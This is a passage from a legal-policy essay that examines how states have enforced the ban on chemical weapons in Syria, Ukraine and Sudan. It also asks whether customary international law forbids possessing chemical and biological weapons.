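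Few governments, if any, had called Syria's stockpile illegal. In July 2012 a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman said the army was guarding the country's chemical weapons and would use them only against foreign aggression. Other governments responded by warning Syria not to use them. The "red line" President Obama announced that August concerned moving or using the weapons, not owning them.

### From a threat of force to accession

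UN inspectors were already in Damascus when the attack took place. In September they confirmed that surface-to-surface rockets had carried sarin, but they had no mandate to say who had fired them. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, and Assad's government blamed the rebels.

The United States and its allies threatened airstrikes. Britain's House of Commons voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) recounts that Syria, under Russian and American pressure, agreed in order to avert the strikes. It acceded to the CWC on 14 September.

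The UN Charter prohibits threats of force, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by such an unlawful threat. Syria could have argued on this ground that the CWC did not bind it, but neither Assad's government nor its successor did. Syria would have gained little from the argument, because on 27 September 2013 the Security Council separately required it to give up its chemical weapons.

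The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which condemned the Ghouta attack as a violation of international law without naming the attacker. The resolution declared that using chemical weapons anywhere threatens international peace and security, but it ordered only Syria not to develop, produce, acquire or keep such weapons.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried most of them abroad, and the last load left in June 2014. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. In less than a year, during a civil war, the government had surrendered most of an arsenal that few had called illegal. But reports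 of chlorine attacks began before the last shipment left.

### From what happened to who did it

Chlorine is hard to control through a ban on possession, because towns need it to purify water and a government's intention to use it as a weapon may not be clear until a helicopter drops a cylinder. In Syria, investigators from three bodies therefore had to establish first whether an attack had taken place and then who was responsible.

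The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in April 2014. It interviewed witnesses, studied medical records and tested samples to determine whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. By 2023 it had concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20 cases. Its mandate did not include naming the attacker.

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. It took up cases where the fact-finding mission had found an attack at least likely. In 2016 it examined nine cases and reached a conclusion in four, holding the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard gas attack.

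The mechanism was also investigating a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before its report was due. In the report, the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for the attack. Russia called the investigation unprofessional, partly because the investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed two more extensions in November, and the mechanism then closed.

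No state has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 the CWC's parties voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It formed an Investigation and Identification Team, which started work a year later. The team, which is not a court, decides whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

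The team's first report covered three attacks on Ltamenah, a town in western Syria, in March 2017. Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime* (2020) quotes the team's finding that an air force helicopter from Hama dropped a cylinder through the roof of a hospital on 25 March, releasing chlorine that affected at least 30 people. The team also found that a fighter-bomber dropped an M4000 bomb containing sarin five days later, affecting at least 60. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*, the team reasoned that attacks of such strategic importance required orders from the highest levels of the armed forces.

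In its second report, the team found that a helicopter controlled by an elite Syrian unit had dropped chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018. Twelve people had symptoms but nobody died, according to Al-Monitor's *Probe finds Syrian air force likely used chlorine* (2021). The third report concerned Douma, near Damascus, where chlorine killed 43 people on 7 April 2018.

Attribution can be slow. A cylinder of chlorine fell near a field hospital outside Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The fact-finding mission confirmed in early 2022 that it had been used as a weapon (OPCW, 2022). The attribution team published its fifth report in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack and a year after Assad fled. The report blamed a Syrian air force helicopter. Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* reports at least 35 injured.

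| Body | Attacks attributed to the Syrian government | Attacks attributed to Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2016–17 | Chlorine: Talmenes (2014), Sarmin and Qmenas (2015). Sarin: Khan Shaykhun (2017) | Mustard gas: Marea (August 2015), Umm Hawsh (2016) |
| OPCW team, 2020–26 | Chlorine: Kafr Zeita (2016), Ltamenah (2017), Saraqib and Douma (2018). Sarin: Ltamenah (twice in 2017) | Mustard gas: Marea (September 2015) |

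Neither body ruled on who was responsible for Ghouta, the deadliest chemical attack of the war. A UN commission of inquiry came close to blaming the Syrian army in 2014, when it found that the attackers probably had access to the army's chemical weapons stockpile.

Assad's government called the OPCW team illegitimate, and Russia still disputes the team's work. In the Security Council debate recorded in *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), the Russian delegate argued that OPCW staff have no authority to assign blame, and that armed groups had controlled much of Syria and used chemicals themselves. Two former OPCW inspectors have also challenged the evidence on Douma.

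Russia is right that the CWC does not expressly mention attribution, but the treaty gives the conference of its parties broad power to ensure compliance. The factual objection is weaker, because most of the attacks blamed on the government came from the air and the rebels had no helicopters. Both bodies also blamed Islamic State when the evidence supported it.

### The airstrikes of 2017 and 2018

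Two days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase it said the aircraft had flown from. A week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

The United States never published a full justification under international law for either operation. In 2017 President Trump said that Syria had broken the CWC and ignored the Security Council, and that preventing the spread and use of chemical weapons was a vital American interest. A Justice Department opinion on the 2018 strikes examined whether the president could order them under the US Constitution. France cited Syria's breaches of the CWC and Resolution 2118. That resolution threatened measures for non-compliance, but the Council would have had to adopt them in a further decision, which Russia could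 veto.

Only Britain set out a legal theory, humanitarian intervention. It claimed that a state may use force without the Security Council's approval if there is convincing evidence of extreme and urgent suffering, no practicable alternative would save lives, and the force is proportionate and strictly limited to relieving the suffering.

Most international lawyers found these justifications inadequate. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and neither applied. Using force to punish a state for a past violation or deter the next one is a reprisal. Armies at war have sometimes claimed a right of reprisal against each other, but the UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states must not use force as a reprisal. The International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility also exclude force from the measures states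 may take in response to a breach.

The British theory avoids the word "reprisal", but very few states accept it. It also fits the strikes poorly, because conventional weapons killed far more Syrians than gas did and the strikes left those weapons mostly untouched. The best argument for the strikes was that Russia's vetoes had blocked every lawful way to enforce the ban. This explains why governments used force but does not give them a legal right to use it.

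On the day of the 2018 strikes, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn them. Three members voted in favour, eight voted against and four abstained. The vote shows political sympathy for the strikes more than agreement that they were legal, since almost none of the states that opposed the Russian draft adopted Britain's legal argument for them. The illegality of the strikes does not count against the ban on gas, because a government can consistently hold that both the attack on Douma and the missile strikes that followed were unlawful.

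It is also unclear whether the strikes worked. The first did not prevent the attacks on Saraqib and Douma. Neither attribution body has blamed the government for any attack since the second strike, though the United States alleged one in May 2019. But by then Assad's forces had recaptured Eastern Ghouta and were winning the war, so they had less reason to use gas.

### Sanctions and the loss of a vote

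In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over the chlorine attacks, so governments imposed their own. That April, the United States sanctioned 271 employees of the Syrian research centre that developed the weapons. In 2018 the European Union created a sanctions list for people and organisations involved in chemical weapons.

After the OPCW team's first report, the organisation's Executive Council of 41 member states adopted a decision against Syria in July 2020, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), the report was the first in which the organisation's staff had formally accused a party of breaking the ban on use.

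The decision gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. The investigation of use had thus led to demands about possession. Inspectors had questioned Syria's original declaration since 2014, but gaps in the declaration alone had not brought a formal penalty.

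Syria met none of the demands. In April 2021 the conference of the CWC's parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria remained fully bound by the CWC, since it would make no sense to release a state from a treaty for violating it. But losing its vote was a minor penalty for a government that had survived missile strikes, and the government did not comply before it fell in December 2024.

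### What Assad had kept

The new Syrian government let inspectors return in March 2025. Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now suspected more than 100 others. By May 2026 its staff had visited over 20 locations and interviewed former weapons specialists. They had also tested decaying buried barrels and found chemical warfare agents in them. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them.

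That May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in central Syria and near the coast. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin, according to a Reuters report quoted in Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026). The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that at least four of the people arrested were already on American, British or European sanctions lists.

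In June Syria declared the munitions, two storage sites, another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the bombs were in "category three", which covers unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemicals. An empty bomb designed for sarin still counts as a chemical weapon under the CWC.

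The discovery also supports the earlier investigations. The United States identified the empty bombs as M4000s, the model the OPCW team had named in its report on Ltamenah. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that the bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta. Russia told the Security Council in September that it still saw no clear proof against the former government.

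The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet all three demands first, but in November 2025 the parties authorised the Council to consider "any progress made" instead. Nineteen of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration were still open, and some involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubted his country could ever produce a completely accurate declaration. In early November, inspectors found more equipment that they suspected belonged to Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

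After Assad fell, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called residual chemical weapons capabilities, so that they would not "fall into the hands of radicals". In the remarks Flatoff quotes, he justified the strikes by the danger that someone might use the weapons and did not mention a legal ban on possessing them. Israel has not ratified the CWC. The Syrian government later complained that repeated Israeli attacks had delayed the search for chemical weapons and endangered the teams destroying them.

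Inspectors found Syria's hidden weapons only after Assad lost power and a new government helped them search. Earlier inspections and sanctions had not revealed them.

### Russia in Ukraine

In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using tear gas as a method of warfare. Ukraine has reported thousands of attacks, typically with grenades dropped from drones to force soldiers out of their trenches. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

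Between November 2024 and June 2025 the OPCW published three reports on samples from the front line in Ukraine, each confirming the presence of CS, a tear gas. The OPCW did not determine who had used it. Its attribution team investigates only Syria, but the 2018 decision also allows OPCW staff to help a government identify the perpetrators of an attack on its own territory. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from March 2026, the UK government welcomed the staff's promise to support such an investigation by Ukraine and accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals".

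The United States, Britain and the European Union sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops and some of their commanders. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, though many of the states that voted against it were probably reacting to the invasion as a whole. The parties have not suspended Russia's voting rights, and Russia can veto Security Council action against it.

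The response has been weaker partly because of Russia's power and partly because of the chemicals involved. Most of the evidence concerns tear gas, which kills far fewer people than sarin. The CWC bans both countries from using tear gas as a method of warfare, but governments have long disputed whether customary law does too. Condemnation of Russia is therefore better evidence of support for the treaty than for the customary rule that binds non-parties. The alleged use of chloropicrin would be a clearer violation of customary law, because chloropicrin is a poisonous gas by any definition.

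### Sudan's army and the missing investigation

The war between Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, began in April 2023. Two years later the United States determined that the government had used chemical weapons in 2024. It did so under a 1991 American law that requires sanctions against governments that use chemical or biological weapons, but not against those that only possess them. The United States imposed the first sanctions in June 2025 and a second round in July 2026, which barred government-owned airlines from flying to or from the United States (Flatoff 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*).

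The American government has not published its evidence, so the public case depends on journalists and private investigators. The television channel France 24 reported that aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and the Al-Jaili oil refinery, both north of Khartoum, in September 2024. The Rapid Support Forces held the refinery at the time. Former OPCW officials later interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two witnesses separately described a military aircraft, barrel-like objects and strange smells at the refinery, and said that about 20 workers had developed acute breathing problems. The former officials called the testimony credible, but could not identify the substance or say definitively that it was a chemical weapon.

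allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) summarises these findings, along with a Washington Post investigation of documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Middle Eastern security officials had supplied the documents. Experts consulted by the newspaper found them credible, but said that only access to the sites and witnesses could settle the matter.

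Sudan denies the allegations. A national committee reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence at the places it examined, and the American ambassador to the OPCW replied that a domestic inquiry cannot replace independent verification. Sudan's UN envoy said that an American team had already inspected four sites and taken samples without presenting any proof, according to the Sudan Tribune (2026).

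The OPCW has not settled the dispute because its staff may not open an investigation themselves. Its head told members in October 2025 that when allegations are credible, "only the States Parties can take decisive action" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). Ukraine can ask for help because it says it is the victim. In Sudan, the accused government controls the territory and does not want to invite investigators. Another party could demand a challenge inspection, which Sudan could not refuse, but the United States has called for access without demanding one.

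On 24 November 2026 the CWC's parties approved five African members of the Executive Council for the term starting in May 2027, and Sudan was not among them. This was a setback for Sudan, but it is weak evidence that the parties meant to punish it. The regional groups share out the seats, and Rwanda, which was not accused of using chemical weapons, lost its place at the same time. Sudan also remains on the Council until May, while the Council examines the allegations against it.

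| | Syria | Russia in Ukraine | Sudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chemicals reported | Sarin, chlorine | Tear gas, chloropicrin | Chlorine |
| International finding on who was responsible | Yes | No | No |
| National sanctions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voting rights in the OPCW suspended | 2021 to 2026 | No | No |
| Foreign airstrikes in response | 2017 and 2018 | No | No |
| Government's answer | Denial | Denial | Denial |

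### Do the violations weaken the rule?

Serbin calls enforcement of the ban inconsistent and worries about further erosion. Plenty of evidence supports this view. The Syrian government kept using chemical weapons for years after promising to give them up, and its ally Russia protected it in the Security Council. Russia has kept its vote in the OPCW. If Sudan's army did drop chlorine in 2024, it may have learned from Syria that using a common industrial chemical is easy to deny and slow to investigate. A commander who expects nothing worse than sanctions several years later has little reason to fear breaking the rule.

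But a rule can still be law when it fails to deter violations. Under the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, a rule is supported when violations of it are denied and condemned, as these have been. Assad's government denied every attack and blamed its enemies. Russia disputed the evidence against Syria but never argued that Syria was allowed to use sarin. In October 2026 Sudan told the Executive Council that it opposed any use of chemical weapons on principle, according to *苏丹重申恪守《禁止化学武器公约》* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

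Governments outside the West have also condemned the use of chemical weapons, adding to the Western governments that the Yugoslavia tribunal quoted in 1995. In the Security Council in September 2026, Bahrain rejected their use by anyone in any circumstances, and Somalia did the same on behalf of three African members. The abstentions in the votes against Syria are harder to interpret, but those votes were about evidence and penalties, not about whether using gas is legal.

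All these states are now parties to the CWC, so most of their denials and protests may reflect only their treaty obligations. The response to Ghouta is better evidence of customary law, because Syria had not yet joined the treaty at the time of the attack.

A second case involved a non-party in peacetime. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died. A year later the United States formally held North Korea responsible and imposed sanctions. But the American law applies if a government has used chemical weapons in violation of international law or has used lethal ones against its own nationals. Kim was North Korean, so the United States did not have to specify which rule North Korea had broken. North Korea denied involvement.

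This evidence suggests that the violations have weakened the ban's power to deter more than its legal status. The law on tear gas, however, could change. If Russia stopped denying that it uses tear gas against soldiers and defended the practice as lawful, as the United States did in Vietnam, it would still be breaking the CWC, but it would give states outside the treaty an argument that customary law permits them to use tear gas in the same way.

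## Does customary law now forbid possession too?

Syria kept a chemical arsenal for years before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and until then few governments called the arsenal itself illegal. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members still outside the treaty. North Korea already has a duty to disarm under a Security Council order. If customary law has come to forbid possession since 2013, the other three are barred from having chemical weapons, as treaty parties are, and a state that withdrew from the treaty would have to stay disarmed.

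### The Nicaragua paragraph

Anyone who doubts that customary law forbids possession can start with *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively and said this proved it planned aggression. In paragraph 269, the International Court of Justice declined to look into the complaint. It held that international law limits a sovereign state's level of armaments only by "such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise", and that this principle applies to all states without exception.

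Read literally, the paragraph comes close to ruling out any customary ban on possessing a weapon, because the Court required acceptance by the state concerned, while custom binds even states that never individually agreed to it.

The words "or otherwise" could include custom, since one can argue that a state accepts a custom by not objecting while it forms. But the judges may well have meant political promises, since a few paragraphs earlier they had discussed whether Nicaragua had bound itself by making such promises to the Organization of American States.

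The Court was discussing how much weaponry a state may have, not which kinds. The United States had complained about the size of Nicaragua's armed forces, and the judges were not considering whether some weapons might be banned altogether. They also wrote almost seven years before states signed the CWC. The paragraph is good authority for the default rule that states may arm themselves as they like and anyone who claims a limit has to prove it, but it doesn't show that no limit can ever be proved.

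### What the states outside have said

Disarmament by the CWC's 193 parties doesn't prove that customary law forbids possession, because the treaty requires them to disarm. The Red Cross rules don't prove it either, since they cover only use in armed conflict.

The literature can give the impression that customary law forbids possession too. Mauri (2022), in *The Use of CBRN Weapons in Armed Conflict*, explains that the CWC covers production and stockpiling as well as use, then says that "the prohibition on chemical weapons" is part of customary law, citing the Red Cross's customary rules. But bans on use and bans on possession have different aims. As Poli explains, the law of war forbids these weapons because they cause unnecessary suffering, whereas disarmament law is meant to make war less likely by reducing the number of weapons. A ban on use can become customary law even if a ban on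 possession does not.

Crawford makes the best case for a customary ban. He writes that no state defends possessing chemical weapons, even as a deterrent, whereas several openly defend keeping nuclear ones. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have all officially denied making or having chemical weapons. A state can also stay outside the CWC without claiming a right to the weapons. In 2003 the OPCW said that "administrative or bureaucratic" obstacles, such as a lack of money and staff to pass the necessary laws, were keeping out the 45 states that had not yet joined. Myanmar, which joined in 2015, blamed "domestic circumstances".

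This answers one objection, that the latecomers wanted to keep a right to gas weapons. But a government that is merely slow to join a treaty has not said that the ban binds it without the treaty.

The denials are weaker evidence than they look, because most predate the CWC. Crawford cites Egyptian statements from 1988 and 1990, Israeli ones from 1987, 1991, 1995 and 1997, and North Korean ones from 1989 and 1995. In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union openly held large chemical arsenals, and hardly anyone thought that general international law forbade this. A government that denied having such weapons in 1988 can't have been conceding that they were illegal. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or an attack on its factories. Iraq's denial that it had gassed the Kurds was different, because it answered an accusation of breaking an existing rule.

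North Korea's accusations are weak evidence that customary law forbids possession. According to Serbin, its government bodies and state media have accused South Korea and the United States of violating international law by possessing chemical weapons, as well as by using them. North Korea is not a party to the CWC, yet it treats possession as unlawful. But both accused countries are parties, so the accusation makes sense even if no customary rule exists.

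Other governments also mention possession and use together. In its 2022 national security strategy, the United States promised to reinforce "norms against the possession and use" of chemical and biological weapons. A norm in a strategy paper could be either a political expectation or a legal rule, and the United States had good reason to want the expectation to spread.

### From reprisal to possession

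Crawford's own claim is cautious. He sees growing support for a customary ban on reprisals with chemical weapons and, "almost as a corollary", for one on possessing them. He does not spell out the steps, but they presumably go like this:

1. Under the Geneva Protocol, many states kept the right to answer gas with gas.
2. They needed a stockpile to do that, so the stockpile had a lawful purpose.
3. If custom now forbids gas even in retaliation, no lawful occasion for firing the shells remains.
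4. A weapon that nobody may ever fire has no lawful reason to exist, so custom forbids keeping it.

A ban on use in all circumstances does not imply a ban on possession. The Hague Regulations banned poison without any exception for retaliation, and nobody concluded that an army broke them by storing it. A government might also keep gas shells it could never lawfully fire, hoping to deter an enemy that doubts it would obey the law. States may want to forbid that too, and they did in the CWC, but in a separate clause from the ban on use in any circumstances. The lack of any lawful use is a good reason for states to adopt a rule against possession, but it isn't evidence that customary law already contains one.

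The argument does support a more modest conclusion. In 1973 SIPRI could argue that stockpiles were compatible with the ban on use because their owners might need them for reprisals. If the third step is right, that defence no longer holds, and a government caught with nerve gas has no respectable explanation for having it.

Whether the third step is right depends partly on how one interprets the reservations to the Geneva Protocol. Governments have withdrawn most of them because, as Zanders explains, they wanted to avoid contradicting the two disarmament conventions. Britain withdrew its last ones in December 2002 and Portugal followed three days later, according to a United Nations report, but withdrawals then stalled.

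NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, lists 23 states that still have reservations. Twenty-one of them, including China, India and the United States, are parties to the CWC. These 21 can no longer lawfully retaliate with gas, because they have promised never to use it under any circumstances. So a reservation may survive only because a foreign ministry never did the paperwork to withdraw it.

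The other two are Israel and North Korea, which have made no such promise about gas. Crawford reads their reservations as implicitly keeping a right of reprisal, although no state appears to argue for that right in public. Given that silence, the reservations probably don't make the two states persistent objectors to a total ban, but they do mean that neither can be cited as having accepted the ban on reprisals. This weakens the case for a total ban in customary law, because the conduct of non-parties is the evidence that can't be attributed to treaty obligations.

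Egypt is not on NTI's list, so its record fits a total ban better. But Zanders reads the Protocol as working like a contract, so that any party may retaliate against a violator, even if it made no reservation.

In December 2012 the UN General Assembly called on states to withdraw their remaining reservations to the Geneva Protocol, by 181 votes to none with four abstentions. The following April, the OPCW published *The Geneva Protocol of 1925* (2013), a paper by Armenia, Belarus, Iran, Russia and South Africa. They argued that a CWC party which kept a right to retaliate with gas was contradicting its obligations under the convention. About reservations in general, they said only that keeping them was "inappropriate". Such mild wording suggests they did not think custom had already made Israel's and North Korea's reservations worthless.

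A customary ban on chemical reprisals is nonetheless more plausible than one on possession. Almost every state has renounced retaliation by treaty, and Serbin thinks the customary rule already matches the CWC's ban, which has no exceptions. But the reservations leave some doubt about the two states for which the answer matters most.

### Orders from the Security Council

Three times between 1991 and 2006, the Security Council imposed duties concerning the possession of chemical and biological weapons on states that might not otherwise have been bound by them.

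Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons and the plants that made them, and to promise not to acquire more. The Council also invited Iraq to reaffirm its existing duty under the Geneva Protocol not to use such weapons. It invited Iraq to take on a new duty not to possess biological weapons by ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which Iraq had only signed.

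Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Egypt, which has never joined the CWC, must therefore stop a private chemist in Cairo from making sarin, but the resolution does not stop the Egyptian army from making it. A committee monitors compliance, mainly by reading governments' reports about themselves, as Poli describes.

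The resolution's lack of a ban on possession by states does not prove that customary law allows them to have chemical and biological weapons. The resolution also covers nuclear weapons, which all five permanent members have, so the Council was never going to ban possession by states, whatever its members thought about chemical or biological weapons. The omission might otherwise have been meaningful, because some lawyers criticised the Council for acting as a world legislature in 2004, and a legislature that thought states had no right to these weapons might have said so.

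Resolution 1718, the order to North Korea, followed the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. Its seventh paragraph extends the order beyond the nuclear programme to all other weapons of mass destruction, including chemical weapons.

An order to disarm does not in itself show that the state was free to stay armed, because the Council can order what the law already requires. Resolution 2118 also ordered Syria not to use chemical weapons, which custom already forbade. The Council's reasons are better evidence of whether custom forbids possession. It has condemned gas attacks as violations of international law, but it based its orders on possession on threats to peace and its own powers under the UN Charter. None of the three resolutions refers to a general rule against having the weapons.

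The Security Council's orders do not directly help create a customary ban on possession. A state that obeys them does so because the Charter requires it, so its compliance, like a party's disarmament under the CWC, doesn't show that it believes custom requires it to disarm. The Council also ordered Iraq, North Korea and later Syria to disarm, but not Egypt or Israel, which suggests that it was dealing with governments it considered dangerous rather than enforcing a standard for everyone. Overall, the orders are weak evidence against a customary ban.

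### North Korea's stockpile

North Korea's chemical weapons would seem the most likely to provoke other governments into declaring possession illegal everywhere. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tons of them, and believes it has been making chemical and biological weapons since the 1980s. According to unofficial assessments, its chemical agents include mustard gas, phosgene, sarin, tabun and V-agents, the family that includes VX, and it has the artillery, missiles and aircraft to deliver them.

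These figures are uncertain. The South Korean estimate is the only official one that is easy to find, and Serbin warns that the real stockpile may be far smaller, older and cruder than people assume. The American government has called the stockpile a threat but has not published its own detailed estimate.

Serbin's legal case against North Korea relies on customary law for a gas attack and on Resolution 1718 for the stockpile. A customary ban on possession would have been a useful second argument against the stockpile, but Serbin does not make it. A careful lawyer would probably leave that argument out if no such ban existed, though the omission is weak evidence because the study is about responding to an attack.

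Serbin reports a more adventurous idea from the leading commentary on the CWC. If the convention's basic prohibitions are also customary law, its parties might be able to adapt its enforcement measures, such as recommending collective sanctions, for use against a non-party. Serbin calls this novel and untested. Using it against a stockpile would assume that the ban on possession is custom, which is the point in dispute. It also would not get inspectors into North Korea, because the convention allows challenge inspections only on a party's territory.

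North Korea is therefore a poor test of custom. Since 2006, other governments have been able to call its chemical weapons illegal by citing the Council's order, so their protests are weak evidence of what they think the law requires of other states. Egypt and Israel would be better tests. No Council order requires either to give up chemical weapons, so a government arguing that they may not possess them would have to rely on custom. Crawford's case for the rule includes no protest against either state on that basis.

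Customary law does not yet forbid possessing chemical weapons. Hardly anyone will defend owning them, and the old legal excuse for it has nearly gone. But almost all disarmament has taken place under a treaty or a Security Council order, and states have not been telling non-parties that they must disarm regardless. If a party withdrew from the CWC and started making sarin, and other governments replied that general international law still forbade it, that would be much better evidence of a customary ban than another state joining the treaty.

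### Biological weapons

The case for a customary ban on possession is stronger for biological weapons, mainly because the reprisal argument is more convincing. An epidemic could hardly be a proportionate response, and nearly every state with a reservation has either withdrawn it or joined the BWC, as North Korea did in 1987. Since 1991 the BWC's parties have repeatedly called, by consensus, for states to withdraw their remaining reservations, as the five governments told the OPCW in 2013.

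Deterrence is also a weaker excuse for keeping biological weapons. A deterrent works only if an enemy knows about it and believes its owner would use it, which is difficult with a weapon nobody can control. According to research cited by Poli, the few known cases of states using biological weapons since the Second World War were mostly small operations to protect a regime, such as killing dissidents. Any government would find it hard to defend that publicly as a reason for keeping anthrax.

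In 1969, President Nixon decided to give up the American biological weapons stockpile, a major act of disarmament that no treaty can explain. But this was a policy choice, so it is evidence of state practice without the belief that the law required it.

The weak point is evidence of general state practice. A customary rule requires states to generally follow it, and because the BWC has no inspectors, nobody can say with much confidence how many do. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that banned it. The BWC's wide membership also raises the same difficulty as the CWC's.

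An international court could still find that customary law forbids every state to possess biological weapons, without stretching the evidence very far. It would rely more on the fact that no state claims a right to possess them than on proof of what is in the world's laboratories. A lawyer advising a government outside both conventions could not safely say that storing anthrax bombs is lawful, but could probably still say so of sarin shells, as long as the government did not use them.

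## Why use and not possession: the explanations tested

The simplest explanation for why customary law bans using chemical weapons but not possessing them is that outsiders can usually tell when someone has used gas, but usually not when someone is storing it.

According to this explanation, an attack produces evidence of what states do and of what they think the law requires, while a hidden weapon produces neither. A gas attack leaves dead and injured people, along with blood, soil and bomb fragments that a laboratory can test. Other governments find out and call the attack illegal. The accused government denies it, and by the reasoning in *Nicaragua* a denial also supports the rule. If a shell stays locked in a bunker, other governments don't know about it and so don't protest, and its owner never has to say whether it thinks the shell is legal.

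If visibility alone explained the difference, customary law would ban the acts that outsiders can see and not the ones they can't, whatever the weapon. This prediction fits gas today, but it fits other weapons, and gas before the 1990s, much less well.

### Why governments keep the doors shut

A government could make its stocks visible by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model to explain why governments seldom do. In the model, one state can try to build a weapon in secret. Its rival can attack, arm in response, or offer a better settlement in return for a promise not to build. If the rival has to rely on its own spies and satellites, the deal works only when cheating doesn't pay. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

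δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. Success would leave the cheater better off by G than getting caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the cheater risks. S is the largest reward possible under the deal for good behaviour. The cheater loses S if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if the programme has not yet succeeded and the rival detects it, which has a chance τ. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts later payoffs.

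Suppose, for illustration, that a programme costs 1, has a 20 per cent chance of success and would bring a gain of 50. Ignoring δ, the temptation is 9. If the reward for good behaviour is at most 15, a cheater must lose it at least 60 per cent of the time. Success exposes the cheater in 20 per cent of cases, so the rival must detect at least half of the remaining attempts.

Inspectors raise τ. If they learned only whether the state was cheating, some level of inspection would make a deal possible however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who search a base for nerve gas also learn how strong its defences are and what else the army keeps there. Past a certain level of access, the rival would gain more by using that knowledge in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal. If catching cheats takes access beyond that level, the two sides cannot agree.

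Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Saddam was at least partly protecting himself.

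Some weapons avoid the problem because other states can count them without sending inspectors. The Washington conference of 1921–22, which also produced the failed article on gas, limited battleships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could follow the work. The great powers never agreed to similar limits on armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had.

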